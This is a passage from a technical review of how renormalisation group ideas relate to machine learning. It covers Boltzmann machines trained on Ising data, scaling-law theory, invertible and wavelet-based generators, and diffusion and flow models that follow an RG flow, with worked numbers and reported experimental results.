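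Schwab and Mehta are right about the exact case, and the counterexample does not invalidate the mapping. Their reply is less reassuring about the approximate steps used in practice. They quote a 1976 warning from Kadanoff and two co-workers that a good approximation to the free energy need not give good values for its derivatives, which include the quantities physicists usually want, such as the magnetisation. Training a Boltzmann machine applies a stricter criterion, because it compares whole distributions. The dispute therefore reveals a weakness in Kadanoff's criterion more than in the networks.

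### Who chooses what to keep

Schwab and Mehta decline to discuss the other criticisms. The main one follows from Lin and colleagues' view that someone must specify which features matter before renormalisation can begin. This makes renormalisation resemble supervised learning, whereas Mehta and Schwab's machines learn from the data alone. Iso and colleagues accept the point and note that anyone interested in short wavelengths would have to keep what the usual procedure discards.

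"Supervised" is not quite the right word, because nobody labels the individual configurations. Once the physicist has chosen to average over blocks, the calculation determines which terms grow and which shrink. But fitting the data does not provide that initial choice, as the machine with 3,200 hidden units shows. Lin and colleagues do accept that unsupervised learning can produce an RG flow if the network has a suitable structure. Their example is MERA, a layered description of quantum states.

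In 2018, Koch-Janusz and Ringel proposed choosing the coarse variables of a region to have as much mutual information as possible with distant regions, a criterion that needs no labels. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the Ising chain with J = 1, for example, the value of a spin carries about 0.08 bits of information about the spin four places to its right, while whether it agrees with its left-hand neighbour carries none. Flipping the whole chain reverses the distant spin but preserves the agreement, so the distant spin is equally likely to take either value whether or not the neighbours agree. The criterion therefore favours the value of the spin, even though agreement between neighbours is a strong regularity that a model of the data has to capture.

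The preference for large scales is still a human choice, but here it is expressed as one general rule. The rule also excludes the uninformative hidden spins that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations. Ordinary training of a Boltzmann machine does not apply this rule, so experiments are needed to determine whether the machine keeps large-scale information.

### Tests on trained machines

In *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch (2020) report the most favourable result. They trained a machine with 6,400 visible and 1,600 hidden units on 80 × 80 Ising samples at temperature T = 4, above the critical temperature of 2.27 (with T = 1/J). A weight matrix can be split into pairs of patterns, one visible and one hidden. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix transmits the pattern. The singular values of the trained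 matrix were almost identical to those of block averaging. The most strongly transmitted patterns were long waves, and each hidden pattern matched its visible partner with the high frequencies removed.

The researchers used overlapping blocks and chose the block size that maximised the agreement, which gave the comparison some freedom. At T = 4 the correlation length is also only about 1.1 grid spacings, far from the critical behaviour that RG was developed to explain. A simpler explanation is also possible, because long waves vary most in Ising samples and any method that keeps the directions of greatest variation will keep them. If the data contained strong fine-grained noise, the same method could keep the noise.

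*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* reports a test nearer the critical point. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained a stack with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units on 30,000 samples of a 32 × 32 model, then measured the correlation between every hidden unit and every visible spin. Most hidden units correlated with one local patch, as block averages do, and the correlations within patches fell off with distance in a similar way. In a larger machine, some units responded to more than one patch.

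De Mello Koch and colleagues then measured the temperature of each layer with a second network, which they had trained to estimate the temperature of Ising samples. Three rounds of block averaging gave estimated temperatures of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, and they took a doubling at each step as the signature of RG. In a stack of three machines trained at the critical temperature, the estimate instead jumped between the first and second layers and then stayed the same for inputs at T = 2.27 and T = 2. For inputs at T = 2.7, the second layer was hotter than the third.

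The mismatch is worse than this comparison suggests. Near the critical point, renormalisation doubles the departure from the critical temperature, not the temperature itself. It should therefore leave a critical sample critical and make a colder one colder, but the trained stack made both hotter. The thermometer may be unreliable on hidden units, since training does not require them to behave like an Ising model. But if they don't behave like one, the layers lack the form invariance that would make them steps of one repeated procedure.

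Iso and colleagues studied a different kind of flow. They trained single machines on 25,000 samples of a 10 × 10 model at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. Then they passed new samples back and forth between the visible and hidden units and tracked the temperature of the visible units.

| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Where the samples end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 100 or fewer | Near the critical temperature |
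| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | Past the critical temperature, then ever hotter |
| 4 to 6 only | 64 or 225 | High temperature |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | Low temperature |

The first row is the surprising one, because RG moves samples away from the critical temperature. The result held even when Iso and colleagues left the two temperatures nearest the critical one out of the training data. They conjecture that critical samples attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size and so combine features of all the temperatures.

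This procedure never reduces the number of spins, so it is not a coarse-graining. It essentially draws samples from the distribution the machine has learned. A machine that fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the whole mixture of training temperatures, so the attraction to the critical temperature is a property of machines that fit imperfectly.

De Mello Koch and colleagues repeated the experiment with 81 hidden units and checked how correlations in the resulting samples fall with distance r. The machine had captured the large-scale pattern of critical samples but not their finer structure. Correlations between spins had the correct critical form, r^(−1/4), but correlations between local energies, which should fall as r^(−2), did not follow a consistent power law. Ordinary simulations on a grid of the same size did give the right power, so the small grid did not cause the discrepancy.

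These experiments support the modest claim that machines trained on Ising data often learn local averages and keep large-scale features. They count against the stronger claim that each layer performs a step of the RG flow. All of them train Boltzmann machines on data from a model with local interactions. De Mello Koch and colleagues note that it may be unclear what "local" means for other data.

### Renormalising the learning process

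Some physicists apply RG to learning itself instead of looking for it in a network's layers. For example, in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) apply it to scaling laws, the power laws that relate a network's error to the amount of training data.

They treat training as a noisy process that produces a probability distribution over the functions a network might compute. For extremely wide networks this distribution is Gaussian, and one can split each function into independent components numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Before the network sees any data, the variance λ_k of component k falls off as k^(−1−α), where α depends on the data and the architecture. After training on P examples, the network has on average learned a fraction

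λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of component k of the target function, where κ measures the noise in training.

Suppose λ_k = 1/k² and P/κ = 10,000. The network has learned 99% of component 10, half of component 100 and 1% of component 1,000. The boundary between learned and unlearned components lies at k = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)), which here is the square root of P/κ, so learning ten times as many components requires a hundred times as much data. If the squared components of the target fall off as k^(−1−β), the error from the unlearned part typically follows a scaling law, falling as P^(−β/(1+α)).

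The coarse-graining step averages over the unlearned components with the highest k, and rescaling then stretches the numbering of the rest to fill the original range. Real networks have finite width, which adds a fourth-order term to the Gaussian theory. This term grows as the steps are repeated, so it is relevant. Because the components are discrete, its growth does not follow a single exponent. Peraza Coppola and colleagues instead give a range, from 2β − 1 to 2β.

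With more data, the procedure removes fewer unlearned components before it reaches the learned ones, so the fourth-order term grows less. Networks that differ in this term at small P become more alike as P increases, and all approach the Gaussian theory. This is a form of universality in the physicist's sense, derived for networks close to Gaussian and data with power-law statistics.

Here the physicist coarse-grains a theory of what the network has learned, whereas Mehta and Schwab claim that the network coarse-grains its own input, one layer at a time. Scale also has a different meaning, because k ranks components by how much data they take to learn, and this ranking need not correspond to distance in an image. The number of layers matters only through its effect on quantities such as λ_k. The theory could therefore predict scaling laws correctly for a network whose layers do nothing like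 renormalisation, and the failed temperature tests do not count against it.

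## Generators built by reversing coarse-graining one level at a time

A designer can build a generator that runs renormalisation in reverse, from coarse to fine, whether or not ordinary networks carry out renormalisation themselves. Each level then has to model structure at only one scale, which should make both training and sampling easier. Most tests of this idea come from physics, where the generator's output can be checked against exact results and long simulations.

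### Invertible blocks

In 2013, Bény proposed such a generator by replacing the quantum operations in MERA, a layered description of quantum states, with random ones. Each layer doubles the resolution, and each coarse site influences only the block of sites beneath it and their near neighbours. The number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of sites, N. Computing the exact probabilities for a small patch takes time proportional to log N, because the patch depends on only a few sites in each layer above it.

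Such a generator can also represent data that have no local Hamiltonian, because changing a coarse layer alters the long-range structure but has little effect on the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Bény expected images to be data of this kind. He ran no experiments, however. Training any layer after the first requires coarse-graining the data with the inverse of the layers already trained, which he identified as the main difficulty.

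Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, avoid the difficulty by using blocks that work in both directions. Each block is an invertible function with adjustable parameters that turns a 2 × 2 group of values into four new ones. Going from data to noise, each level has two stages:

1. Blocks called disentanglers reduce the correlations between neighbouring values.
2. Blocks called decimators, which overlap the disentanglers, pass one of their four outputs to the next level and set the other three aside.

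Training pushes the values that each level sets aside towards independent Gaussian noise. On a 16 × 16 grid, the first level sets aside 192 values, the second 48 and the third 12, and the last block leaves 4, for 256 in all. To generate a configuration, one draws 256 independent Gaussian numbers, feeds each in at its own level and runs the blocks backwards. The network keeps all the information, so this version of renormalisation does have an inverse.

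Both kinds of block are necessary. With disentanglers alone, each layer spreads influence by a fixed distance, so correlating opposite sides of the grid requires a depth proportional to its width. Decimators alone form a tree whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the width, but all correlations between two halves of the grid must then pass through a few values at the top, even those between adjacent sites on either side of the dividing line. Combining the two avoids this bottleneck and keeps the depth logarithmic, at about ten levels for a grid 1,024 sites wide.

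Invertibility also makes the probability of any configuration x exactly computable. If z is the noise that produces x, then

ln q(x) = ln p(z) − ln |det(∂x/∂z)|.

The determinant measures how much the network stretches volumes. For example, a network that doubles a single variable spreads the same probability over twice the range, which halves the density and so subtracts ln 2 from the log-density. In a network of many blocks, the blocks' contributions to the log-density add up.

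There are two ways to train the network. With samples, one maximises the average of ln q(x) over the data. Physicists often have an energy function H(x) instead, and no quick way to obtain samples. Li and Wang therefore let the network generate its own configurations and minimise the average of

ln q(x) + H(x).

This average equals the true free energy, −ln Z, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's distribution from the target. It can never fall below the free energy, so a lower value is always an improvement and overfitting is not a concern. But it penalises omissions only weakly. The Ising model is unchanged when every spin flips, so positive and negative magnetisations are equally likely. A network that reproduced the positive half of the distribution perfectly but never generated the negative half would be only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 above the minimum. Training on samples would penalise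 the same omission without limit.

Li and Wang tested the method on a 16 × 16 Ising model at the critical coupling, rewritten with continuous variables. The estimated free energy approached the exact value but did not reach it, and some dependence remained between the noise variables. They then used the network to speed up hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC), a standard simulation method that uses the slope of the energy function to move a configuration. The mean squared magnetisation quickly settled at the correct value when HMC acted on the noise variables, but had not settled after the same number of steps when it acted on the original variables. HMC on the original variables is a fairly weak baseline, since specialised cluster algorithms, which flip whole groups of spins at once, simulate the Ising model much faster.

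### RG-Flow and images

*RG-Flow* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies the same architecture to images, using 4 × 4 blocks and training on samples. It also replaces the Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The density of two independent Gaussian variables depends only on the distance from the origin, so the points (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) are equally probable. Gaussian noise therefore doesn't favour storing a feature in one variable over spreading it across several. The Laplace density decreases with the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for the first point and 2.83 for the second, so it favours using a single variable.

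Hu and colleagues measure a variable's effect by computing its receptive field, the average change in each pixel when the variable changes slightly. In a model of 32 × 32 face photographs, variables near the bottom of the hierarchy controlled a single eye or eyebrow, and variables at the next level up controlled a pair of eyebrows. At the top level, 30 variables had visible effects. They could interpret six of these, which controlled gender, emotion, lighting, head direction, hair colour and skin colour.

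The hierarchy also reduces the number of noise variables that must be adjusted to repair a damaged patch (inpainting), where the aim is to make the completed picture as probable as possible. The region that the patch can influence expands from level to level, but the grid becomes coarser at the same rate, so each level contributes a roughly constant number of variables. An image of width L has about log L levels, so the total to adjust is O(log L), compared with O(L²) when every variable can affect every pixel. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 adds one level and a fixed number of variables to adjust, whereas the total number of noise variables rises from 3,072 to 12,288.

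At a width of 32 the saving is modest, since repairing a 10 × 10 patch still involved about 1,200 of the 3,072 variables. Over 15 pictures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) averaged 38.7, against 37.0 for Real NVP, a globally connected flow network that adjusted all its variables. Real NVP scored only 23.2 when limited to 1,200 variables, but Hu and colleagues chose these at random, so many probably had little to do with the patch.

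The results for generating whole images are mixed. The table gives two metrics, and lower is better for both. Bits per dimension measures how improbable real images are under the model. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares generated and real images using the features of a trained classifier.

| Dataset | Bits, RG-Flow | Bits, Real NVP | FID, RG-Flow | FID, Real NVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
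| Synthetic ovals of one colour | 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 50.4 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 31.3 | 11.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3.35 | 3.61 | 98.5 | 126 |
| Chairs | 0.930 | 0.933 | 36.2 | 73.8 |

RG-Flow did best on the ovals, which Hu and colleagues designed to have one global feature, the colour, and one local feature, the orientation. Even there, the architecture only partly explains the result, because with Gaussian noise RG-Flow needed 1.60 bits, more than Real NVP, although its FID of 7.42 was still much better than Real NVP's.

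### Splitting an image with wavelets

Li and Wang's network learns which variables to keep. Wavelet models use a fixed rule instead. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, replaces the four pixels a, b, c and d of a 2 × 2 block with

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

The first number is twice the block's average and goes into the coarse image. The other three, the wavelet coefficients, record differences within the block. Together, the four numbers determine the original pixels.

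Let x_j be the coarse image after j splits and w_j the wavelet coefficients separated at the j-th split. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels. The first split produces 3,072 wavelet coefficients, the second 768 and the third 192, which leaves a coarse image of 8 × 8. The 64 coarse values and 4,032 wavelet coefficients again make 4,096 numbers. The rules of probability then give, up to a constant that depends on how one scales the variables,

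p(x) = p(x₃) p(w₃|x₃) p(w₂|x₂) p(w₁|x₁).

This factorisation is exact, as it would be for any distribution and in any order. It is useful because each conditional distribution can be much easier to handle than p(x). *Wavelet Conditional Renormalization Group* (Marchand, Ozawa and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters most near a critical point.

### Why conditioning by scale helps

A field on a grid is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, the variance of a wave's amplitude grows as the wavelength to the power 7/4. On a grid 64 sites wide, the longest waves are 32 times as long as the shortest, so their variance is about 430 times as large. On a grid 1,024 sites wide, the ratio is about 55,000. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is called the condition number, and a problem is ill-conditioned when this number is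 large.

Ill-conditioning slows sampling because a simulation that changes one site at a time needs many small moves to alter a long wave. The number of sweeps through the grid grows roughly as the square of its width, a problem known as critical slowing down. Ill-conditioning also slows learning the couplings from data, because gradient descent must take steps small enough for the direction in which the error curves most sharply, and these steps are far too small for the flattest directions.

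Once the coarse image x₁ is fixed, only the coefficients w₁ remain to be drawn. They mainly describe waves two to four pixels long, whose variances differ by a factor of only about 2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4. The next set covers waves four to eight pixels long, whose variances differ by the same factor, and rescaling gives every set the same overall variance. The generator still produces the long waves, but on a coarse grid, where they are only a few sites long.

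Marchand and colleagues prove that the variances stay within fixed bounds at every scale if the field's variances follow a power law and the wavelet separates wavelengths well enough. For Gaussian fields, the number of sweeps at each level therefore does not grow with the size of the grid, so the total work is proportional to the number of pixels. For other fields, they rely on the physical argument that small-scale fluctuations settle quickly once the large scales are fixed, and they describe a full proof as an open problem.

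Their model does not use a neural network. The energy of each conditional distribution contains products of two wavelet coefficients and an adjustable function of the value at each site. They tested it on systems defined on 32 × 32 grids, including the φ⁴ model, a relative of the Ising model in which each site has a real number that tends to be near one of two opposite values. From 10,000 samples at the critical point, the method reproduced the distribution of site values and closely recovered the original energy function.

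A harder test used simulated maps of how dark matter distorts the light of distant galaxies. The generated maps matched the simulations, including their rare bright spots. The φ⁴ model needed an adjustable function only at the finest scale, but the energy for these maps contained one at every scale, and these functions act over long distances. This supports Bény's suggestion that a hierarchy of simple local steps can describe data whose Hamiltonian is not local.

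### Wavelets in diffusion models

The same ill-conditioning affects diffusion models. Guth, De Bortoli and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling* that, for Gaussian data, the number of steps an ordinary diffusion model needs for a given accuracy is at most proportional to the cube of the condition number. They estimate that the condition number of photographs grows in proportion to their width, so doubling the width multiplies this upper limit by eight. If a separate diffusion model generates the wavelet coefficients at each scale, the limit does not depend on image size.

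The widely used cascaded diffusion models also begin with a small image and enlarge it in stages. But at each stage they add noise to the whole finer image, including the coarse part already supplied by the previous stage. Guth and colleagues add noise only to the wavelet coefficients, which removes the ill-conditioning.

For the φ⁴ model at its critical point, the ordinary diffusion model's error depended strongly on grid size, but the wavelet model's error hardly did. Guth and colleagues also generated 128 × 128 face photographs, starting from coarse 32 × 32 images. With 16 steps at each scale, the wavelet model produced clear faces, while an ordinary model with 16 steps produced noisy ones. The wavelet model reached its best FID in at least a hundred times fewer steps than the ordinary model.

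That best FID was about 20, though, and ordinary diffusion models get below 10 with thousands of steps and a better schedule. Guth and colleagues attribute the gap to the 32 × 32 starting image, which is still ill-conditioned. They also acknowledge that other ways of speeding up diffusion sometimes offer a better balance between quality and time. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about why diffusion is slow than about which generator to use.

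### From 16 sites to 2,048

Newer work applies the idea to much larger grids. Hasenfratz, Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalization-guided cascade upscaling for lattice field generation*, start with 16 × 16 configurations of the critical φ⁴ model and double the width seven times. At each doubling, an invertible network fills in the missing sites, and 500 sweeps of HMC correct short-distance errors.

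Hasenfratz and colleagues train the network only on 32 × 32 configurations and reuse it at every level. This requires each coarse configuration to follow the same φ⁴ Hamiltonian as the fine one, whereas ordinary block averages would introduce extra terms. They therefore use a weighted average over 7 × 7 sites, tuning nine coefficients until coarse-grained 32 × 32 configurations have nearly the same statistics as directly simulated 16 × 16 ones. With this choice, the Hamiltonian approximately keeps its form under coarse-graining, and at the critical point its couplings stay the same as well.

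At a width of 2,048, the measured large-scale quantities still agreed with the known values. Extending a configuration to that size took tens of seconds on hardware comparable to a laptop. By extrapolation, HMC alone would need about 100 days to produce one independent configuration. Cluster algorithms are much faster for φ⁴, but nobody knows how to extend them to the theories of quarks and gluons that Hasenfratz and colleagues ultimately want to study.

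The method has two limitations. Without the correcting sweeps, short-distance quantities drift from their true values as the grid grows. Each large configuration also inherits its large-scale structure from a 16 × 16 one, so any error there can persist through all seven doublings, although Hasenfratz and colleagues found no significant sign of this. The companion paper, *Renormalization-guided inverse blocking for lattice field generation* (2026), takes it as the method's central premise that the coarse grid should supply this slow, large-scale structure before any simulation on the fine grid begins.

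In *Scalable Generative Sampling and Multilevel Estimation for Lattice Field Theories Near Criticality*, Singha, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) keep a subset of the original sites as the coarse configuration instead of averaging. At the finest level, their generator draws each new site after its nearest neighbours. A simple mixture of Gaussians provides a first guess from those neighbours, and an invertible network refines it. On large grids near the critical point of the φ⁴ model, autocorrelation times were orders of magnitude shorter than with HMC. They correct the remaining errors by reweighting the samples, which requires no further simulation.

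### Maximum entropy at every level

The models so far go from coarse to fine because this makes the calculation easier. *Hierarchical Maximum Entropy via the Renormalization Group* (Asadi, 2025) describes a problem whose solution inherently goes from coarse to fine. The usual principle of maximum entropy selects the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with a given average energy, and so assumes as little as possible beyond that average. Asadi instead maximises a weighted sum of the entropies at every level of coarse-graining.

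To find the solution, one coarse-grains the ordinary maximum-entropy distribution, raises the resulting probabilities to a power less than one, and rescales them to sum to one. One then repeats these steps at the next level. Sampling starts at the coarsest level and adds detail according to the conditional probabilities from each earlier stage.

In an Ising chain with J = 1 and two equally weighted levels, summing out every second spin leaves a chain with J = 0.66. Raising the coarse chain's distribution to the required power of ½ halves the coupling to 0.33, so 66% of its neighbouring spins agree instead of 79%. The rule for inserting the missing spins does not change.

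Asadi calls the power step "renormalization", although it does not rescale lengths. The step makes the coarse chain more varied than it would be under the original model, so the method does not reproduce a given Hamiltonian. The method suits someone who knows only an average and wants to avoid unjustified assumptions at every scale. The work is theoretical, and its worked examples cover only simple families such as Gaussian distributions and the Ising chain.

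### Choices that remain open

These models differ in which variables they keep. Block averages are compact in space but separate wavelengths poorly. Wilson's original calculation used functions that separate wavelengths sharply but spread far across the grid. Marchand and colleagues use Daubechies wavelets as a compromise. Learned variables can adapt to the data, but they may not be the ones a physicist would choose. For example, RG-Flow's coarse images of faces sometimes had the wrong colours, because the training objective depends only on the finished picture.

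Another choice is whether to use the same parameters at every scale. The Ising chain needs different ones. A new spin joins two agreeing neighbours with probability 98% when J rises from 0.66 to 1, but 93% at the next coarser level. Sharing all parameters is exact only when the system is scale invariant, which is why Hasenfratz and colleagues can reuse one network at the critical point. Hu and colleagues use separate parameters at each level, as do Guth and colleagues. *Multi-scale Generative Modeling for Fast Sampling* (2024) combines a diffusion model at the coarsest scale with a network that shares its parameters across the finer scales, and reports comparable performance with far fewer parameters.

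Designers must also decide how far the conditioning should reach. Marchand and colleagues include direct products of wavelet coefficients only within a scale and between neighbouring scales. Guth and colleagues' networks for faces include attention layers, which can connect distant parts of the image, so their results do not show that local conditioning is enough for photographs. RG-Flow imposes strict locality, and its FID on faces was nearly three times that of Real NVP. Locality may explain the worse score, but the two models also use different noise distributions, and Hu and colleagues did not test the two differences separately on faces.

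## Diffusion and flow models that follow a renormalisation flow

The generators in the previous section jump between a few fixed resolutions, whereas diffusion and flow models change a configuration gradually. Renormalisation also has a gradual form, the exact RG, in which the boundary between coarse and fine scales moves continuously. Several recent models use an exact RG flow as the path from data to noise and generate new data by running it backwards.

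### Adding noise as a form of coarse-graining

Physicists call the waves that make up an image Fourier modes and label each by its wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, so fine detail has large k. A slight blur weakens every wave, especially the fine ones. Blurring alone loses no information, because one could in principle amplify the weakened waves again. Adding a little random noise after each blur prevents this recovery, because the noise swamps the weakened waves.

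If one repeats the two operations in small steps, with a suitable noise strength, the amplitude φ_k of each wave turns into

√K φ_k + √(1 − K) ε_k/k, with K = exp(−k²/Λ²),

where ε_k is standard Gaussian noise. The cutoff Λ (Lambda) starts large and falls as the process continues. K is close to 1 for waves with k well below Λ and close to 0 for waves well above it. The process therefore turns the finest waves into noise first and the longest waves last, so a generator that reverses it creates the broad outline before the detail.

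At the end, each wave is noise with variance 1/k². Masuki and Ashida (2025), in *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows*, found that the variance of the waves in face photographs and protein structures also falls roughly as 1/k².

The exact RG divides waves in the same way. In 1984 Joseph Polchinski derived how the Hamiltonian must change as Λ falls to keep the correlations among the remaining long waves exactly the same. After a rescaling that keeps the noise at a fixed variance, his equation describes a probability distribution that spreads and drifts, as in a diffusion model. Matsumoto, Tanaka and Tsuchiya (2020) showed in *Renormalization group and diffusion equation* that the correlations of blurred configurations in the original model match those of unblurred configurations in the coarse-grained model.

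An ordinary diffusion model adds white noise, which has the same variance for every wave. This also hides fine detail first, because the fine waves in natural data are weaker. For data whose waves have variance 1/k², the table gives the share of each wave's variance that still comes from the data under white noise of variance 1/Λ² and under the RG schedule above.

| Wavenumber | White noise | RG schedule |
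|---|---|---|
| Λ/4 | 94% | 94% |
| Λ/2 | 80% | 78% |
| Λ | 50% | 37% |
| 2Λ | 20% | 1.8% |
| 4Λ | 6% | 0.00001% |

The schedules treat long waves almost identically but differ greatly for short ones. White noise leaves some trace of the data in waves far beyond the cutoff. Under the RG schedule, those waves are almost pure noise with a known distribution, so the generator can ignore them until it reaches their scale.

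### The optimal-transport interpretation

In *Renormalization group flow as optimal transport* (2023), Cotler and Rezchikov gave the exact RG a geometric interpretation by showing that its flow reduces the relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference distribution) as steeply as possible for a given amount of transport. The amount of transport is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is defined here by the smallest mean squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

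For the exponential cutoff above, this follows from the velocity that Masuki and Ashida derive for their flow-matching model. It is proportional to

−∇ ln[p(φ)/p_G(φ)],

where p is the current distribution of configurations φ and p_G is the final Gaussian one. Each configuration moves in the direction in which its probability, relative to the Gaussian, falls fastest. The only unknown is ∇ ln p, called the score, which is also what a diffusion model has to learn.

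This explains why a diffusion model can reverse an RG flow but gives no reason to prefer an RG schedule. Ordinary diffusion towards white noise is also a steepest descent of relative entropy, with white noise as the reference. Steepest descent at each moment also does not guarantee the most efficient overall path from data to noise.

In *Renormalizing Diffusion Models* (2023), Cotler and Rezchikov train diffusion models to reverse a chosen RG scheme for field theories on a grid. They also use diffusion models to search for the lowest-energy states of quantum field theories.

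### Proteins and photographs

Masuki and Ashida applied the approach to data with an unknown Hamiltonian. For proteins, their 2025 model generates the positions of one carbon atom per amino acid, given features computed from the amino-acid sequence. They trained it on 232,646 known structures. Generation takes about 90 steps, and doubling a protein's length adds fewer than six.

On 182 test proteins, the RG model was more accurate on every measure used than an ordinary diffusion model with the same network and number of steps. In tests that generated 100 structures for each of several proteins, the RG model's accuracy scores formed a single sharp peak, while the ordinary model's formed two because some of its attempts were much worse than others. The RG model was still less accurate than AlphaFold2, which predicts a single structure, and about one attempt in 15 failed to produce a structure.

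For images, they trained both kinds of model on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on 64 × 64 faces, with 200, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. The RG model had the better FID, and its advantage grew as the number of steps fell. With a few hundred steps, it matched an ordinary model that used 1,000.

The noise itself cannot explain the gain on images. For these experiments, Masuki and Ashida chose a gentler cutoff, K = Λ²/(Λ² + k²). Substituting it into the formula for a noisy wave gives

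√K (φ_k + ε_k/Λ).

The expression in brackets is the original wave plus white noise of variance 1/Λ², as in an ordinary diffusion model. The factor √K is an exactly invertible blur, so the noisy image contains the same information as in ordinary diffusion at the same noise level. The white-noise column of the table therefore describes both.

The improvement must come from other parts of the design: the spacing of the noise levels, the scaling and weighting of waves during training, or the layers that remove waves beyond the cutoff. The spacing is a likely candidate, because Masuki and Ashida found that the first few noising steps in the ordinary model already take the images far from the data, so the generator produces most of the structure in its last few steps. The RG schedule spends equal time on each halving of Λ and needs no tuning for image size, but a designer could use the same spacing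 with white noise. The baseline was a conventionally tuned standard diffusion model, and Masuki and Ashida suggest combining their schedule with later methods for faster sampling.

### Why local flows fail at intermediate noise

The flow-matching model that Masuki and Ashida published in August 2026 uses the exponential cutoff, which does separate the scales. They aim to generate a coherent whole with a network that processes only small patches.

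Generating a large image in patches can reduce computation. Many image generators use self-attention, which compares every part of the image with every other part. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of pixels and multiplies the number of pairs by 16. If the network instead generates one 16 × 16 area at a time, and takes as input only the 32 × 32 patch around it, the same doubling only quadruples the number of patches, and so the number of pairs. The table gives the number of pairs for a network that compares individual pixels.

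| Image width | Pairs in the whole image | Pairs within patches |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 17 million | 17 million |
| 128 | 268 million | 67 million |
| 256 | 4.3 billion | 268 million |
| 512 | 69 billion | 1.1 billion |

The overlapping patches don't reduce the count at a width of 64, but they reduce it by a factor of 64 at a width of 512. Processing the coarser versions of the image as well adds at most a third to the count.

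An ordinary flow model restricted to patches produces incoherent images. A toy distribution from the same paper helps to explain why. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every site takes the value z plus a small local fluctuation. Suppose there are 1,024 sites and the network sees 25 of them. Its ability to infer z depends on how much noise the flow has added:

- With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the average over 25 sites has an error of about 0.1, so any patch reveals z.
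- With noise of 100, even the average over all 1,024 sites has an error of about 3. The whole configuration says little about z, so seeing more of it hardly helps.
- With noise of 5, the average over a patch has an error of 1 and gives the wrong sign 16% of the time. The average over all sites has an error of only 0.16, which makes z practically certain.

At the intermediate level, the correct velocity at each site depends on sites far outside the patch. A local network can only average over the possibilities consistent with its patch, so different regions can settle on different values of z. Masuki and Ashida cite several recent analyses that find the difficulty at this stage, in both diffusion and flow matching.

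### Removing and restoring waves

The RG path avoids this problem by settling large-scale features on a grid small enough for one patch to cover. Training works as follows:

1. Take a training image and a random time, which fixes Λ.
2. Mix each wave with noise according to the formula for the exponential cutoff. (A small constant added to k² keeps the noise finite for the longest waves.)
3. Reduce the result to the grid used at that scale and cut it into patches.
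4. Train the network to predict the velocity in the target area of each patch.

A formula gives the exact velocity when the original image is known. The network receives only the noisy patch, so it learns the average velocity over all originals that could have produced that patch.

The reduction in step 3 uses the separation of scales. Once the finest waves have become independent noise, they can be discarded. Going from a 64 × 64 grid to a 32 × 32 one discards 3,072 of the 4,096 waves and rebuilds the picture from the other 1,024. In their experiments on one-dimensional data, Masuki and Ashida discarded waves only after K had fallen below one ten-thousandth for them, because a smooth cutoff never separates the scales completely.

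To return to the finer grid, the generator draws 3,072 new values from the known Gaussian distribution and combines them with the coarse picture. The flow then gradually shapes these values into detail that fits the picture. The wavelet generators of the previous section instead have to learn the distribution of the detail they add.

### The locality theorem

How much of its surroundings does the network need to see? Masuki and Ashida consider a buffer of width ℓ around each target area and bound the total error in the velocity by a constant times

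e^(−cΛℓ) L^α ln L.

Here L is the width of the image and c is a positive constant. For two-dimensional data, α is 1 if the Hamiltonian is local and 4/3 if there are hidden variables. The error falls exponentially as the buffer widens, but a larger image has more places for errors to occur. To keep the Wasserstein distance between the generated distribution and the true one below ε, it is enough to have a buffer whose width grows as

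(1/Λ)[ln L + ln(1/ε)].

On the original grid, 1/Λ eventually becomes as large as the image. Halving the grid's resolution each time Λ halves cancels this growth and leaves only the logarithms. If the constant in front were one grid cell and ε were 0.01, the buffer would need 8.8 cells for an image 64 pixels wide, 9.5 for 128 and 11.5 for 1,024. Each doubling of the width adds about 0.7 cells. The theorem does not determine the constant, so it cannot predict the image size at which patches become worthwhile.

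The proof rests on four main assumptions:

- The Hamiltonian of the data is local, or becomes local once one fixes hidden variables such as a person's age and pose.
- A patch reveals nearly everything that the whole image reveals about those hidden variables, and the missing information shrinks exponentially as the buffer widens.
- Both properties survive along the RG flow, over distances that grow as 1/Λ.
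- A small change in the configuration changes the local velocity by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption, that interactions at scale Λ are local. Given this, it shows that a patchwise generator built on those interactions stays close to the true distribution. Physicists have proved similar locality for some field theories, but Masuki and Ashida need a stronger form, and for photographs the assumption remains a conjecture. The fourth assumption is less critical, because they prove a similar result without it for a version of the generator that adds noise as it runs. The theorem covers the path on the original grid. The version with shrinking grids also relies on the discarded waves being independent noise, which is very nearly true.

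A magnet at its critical point has an infinite correlation length, but its interactions are local, so the theorem covers it if the assumptions hold. Masuki and Ashida therefore suggest using the method to sample critical systems, where ordinary simulations slow down.

### Tests on chains, waves and faces

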